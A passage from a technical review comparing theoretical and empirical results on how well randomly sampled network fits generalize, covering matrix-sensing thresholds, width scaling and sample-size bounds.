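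In matrix sensing, each measurement gives only one number. For a two-layer network and a 5 by 5 target W* of rank one, the set of weights that produce W* has 21 fewer dimensions than the whole weight space at width five, and 25 fewer at width eight or more. The thresholds are therefore 22 and 26 measurements. The matrix has only 25 entries, so the theorem is of no use at width eight or more. With 15 measurements, as in the main experiments of Alexander and colleagues, an exact fit drawn at random from a two-layer network almost never equals W*, so sampling can succeed only by drawing matrices close to W*.

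Guess and Check finds approximate fits. Yoshida and colleagues show that, with high probability, a weight setting within a small distance of an exact fit has a test loss of at most a multiple of that distance squared. They ran Guess and Check on linear networks with two, four and six layers, collecting 1,000 fits with a training loss below 0.01 for each training-set size. As predicted, test losses were low when the training-set size was above the threshold. They also tested LeNet on MNIST, but used Adam to generate most of the fits because sampling was too slow. That experiment is weaker evidence about sampling, although a gradient-free search method gave largely similar results.

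### Large width at a fixed number of examples

Theorem 1 of Alexander and colleagues, on the failure of sampling in wide networks, keeps the number of measurements fixed while width grows. None of the guarantees for nonlinear networks apply in that limit. Each neuron that the student has beyond the teacher's must be inactive or have no effect, which lowers the probability that a randomly sampled student copies the teacher by a constant factor. The negative logarithm of that probability, and with it the required number of examples, therefore grows in proportion to width. Yoshida and colleagues' threshold for nonlinear networks grows in the same way, because the weights from the extra neurons to the teacher's neurons must be zero.

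The earlier example with ten inputs and two teacher neurons shows the growth:

| Student width | Examples for an error below 10% (Buzaglo and colleagues) | Examples for zero error (Yoshida and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 34 |
| 100 | 1,430 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 11,320 | 1,024 |

The last column is smaller because each example there gives an exact real number, while each classification example gives only one of two labels. With 1,430 labelled examples, raising the width from 100 to 1,000 raises the bound on the test error from 10% to 79%, which is above the 50% error of random guessing. Madhow and Wang's bound also grows in proportion to depth, so it does not reproduce the benefit of depth for sampling rank-one targets.

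These are upper bounds on the error, so they do not show that sampling gets worse in wide nonlinear networks. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, sampling's accuracy stayed well above chance at every width. The linear theorem is stricter because it concerns only the error along unseen directions. A new picture of a 7 is far from orthogonal to the training pictures of 7s, and even a very wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images. A sampled network can therefore classify many new images correctly without learning anything about the unseen directions.
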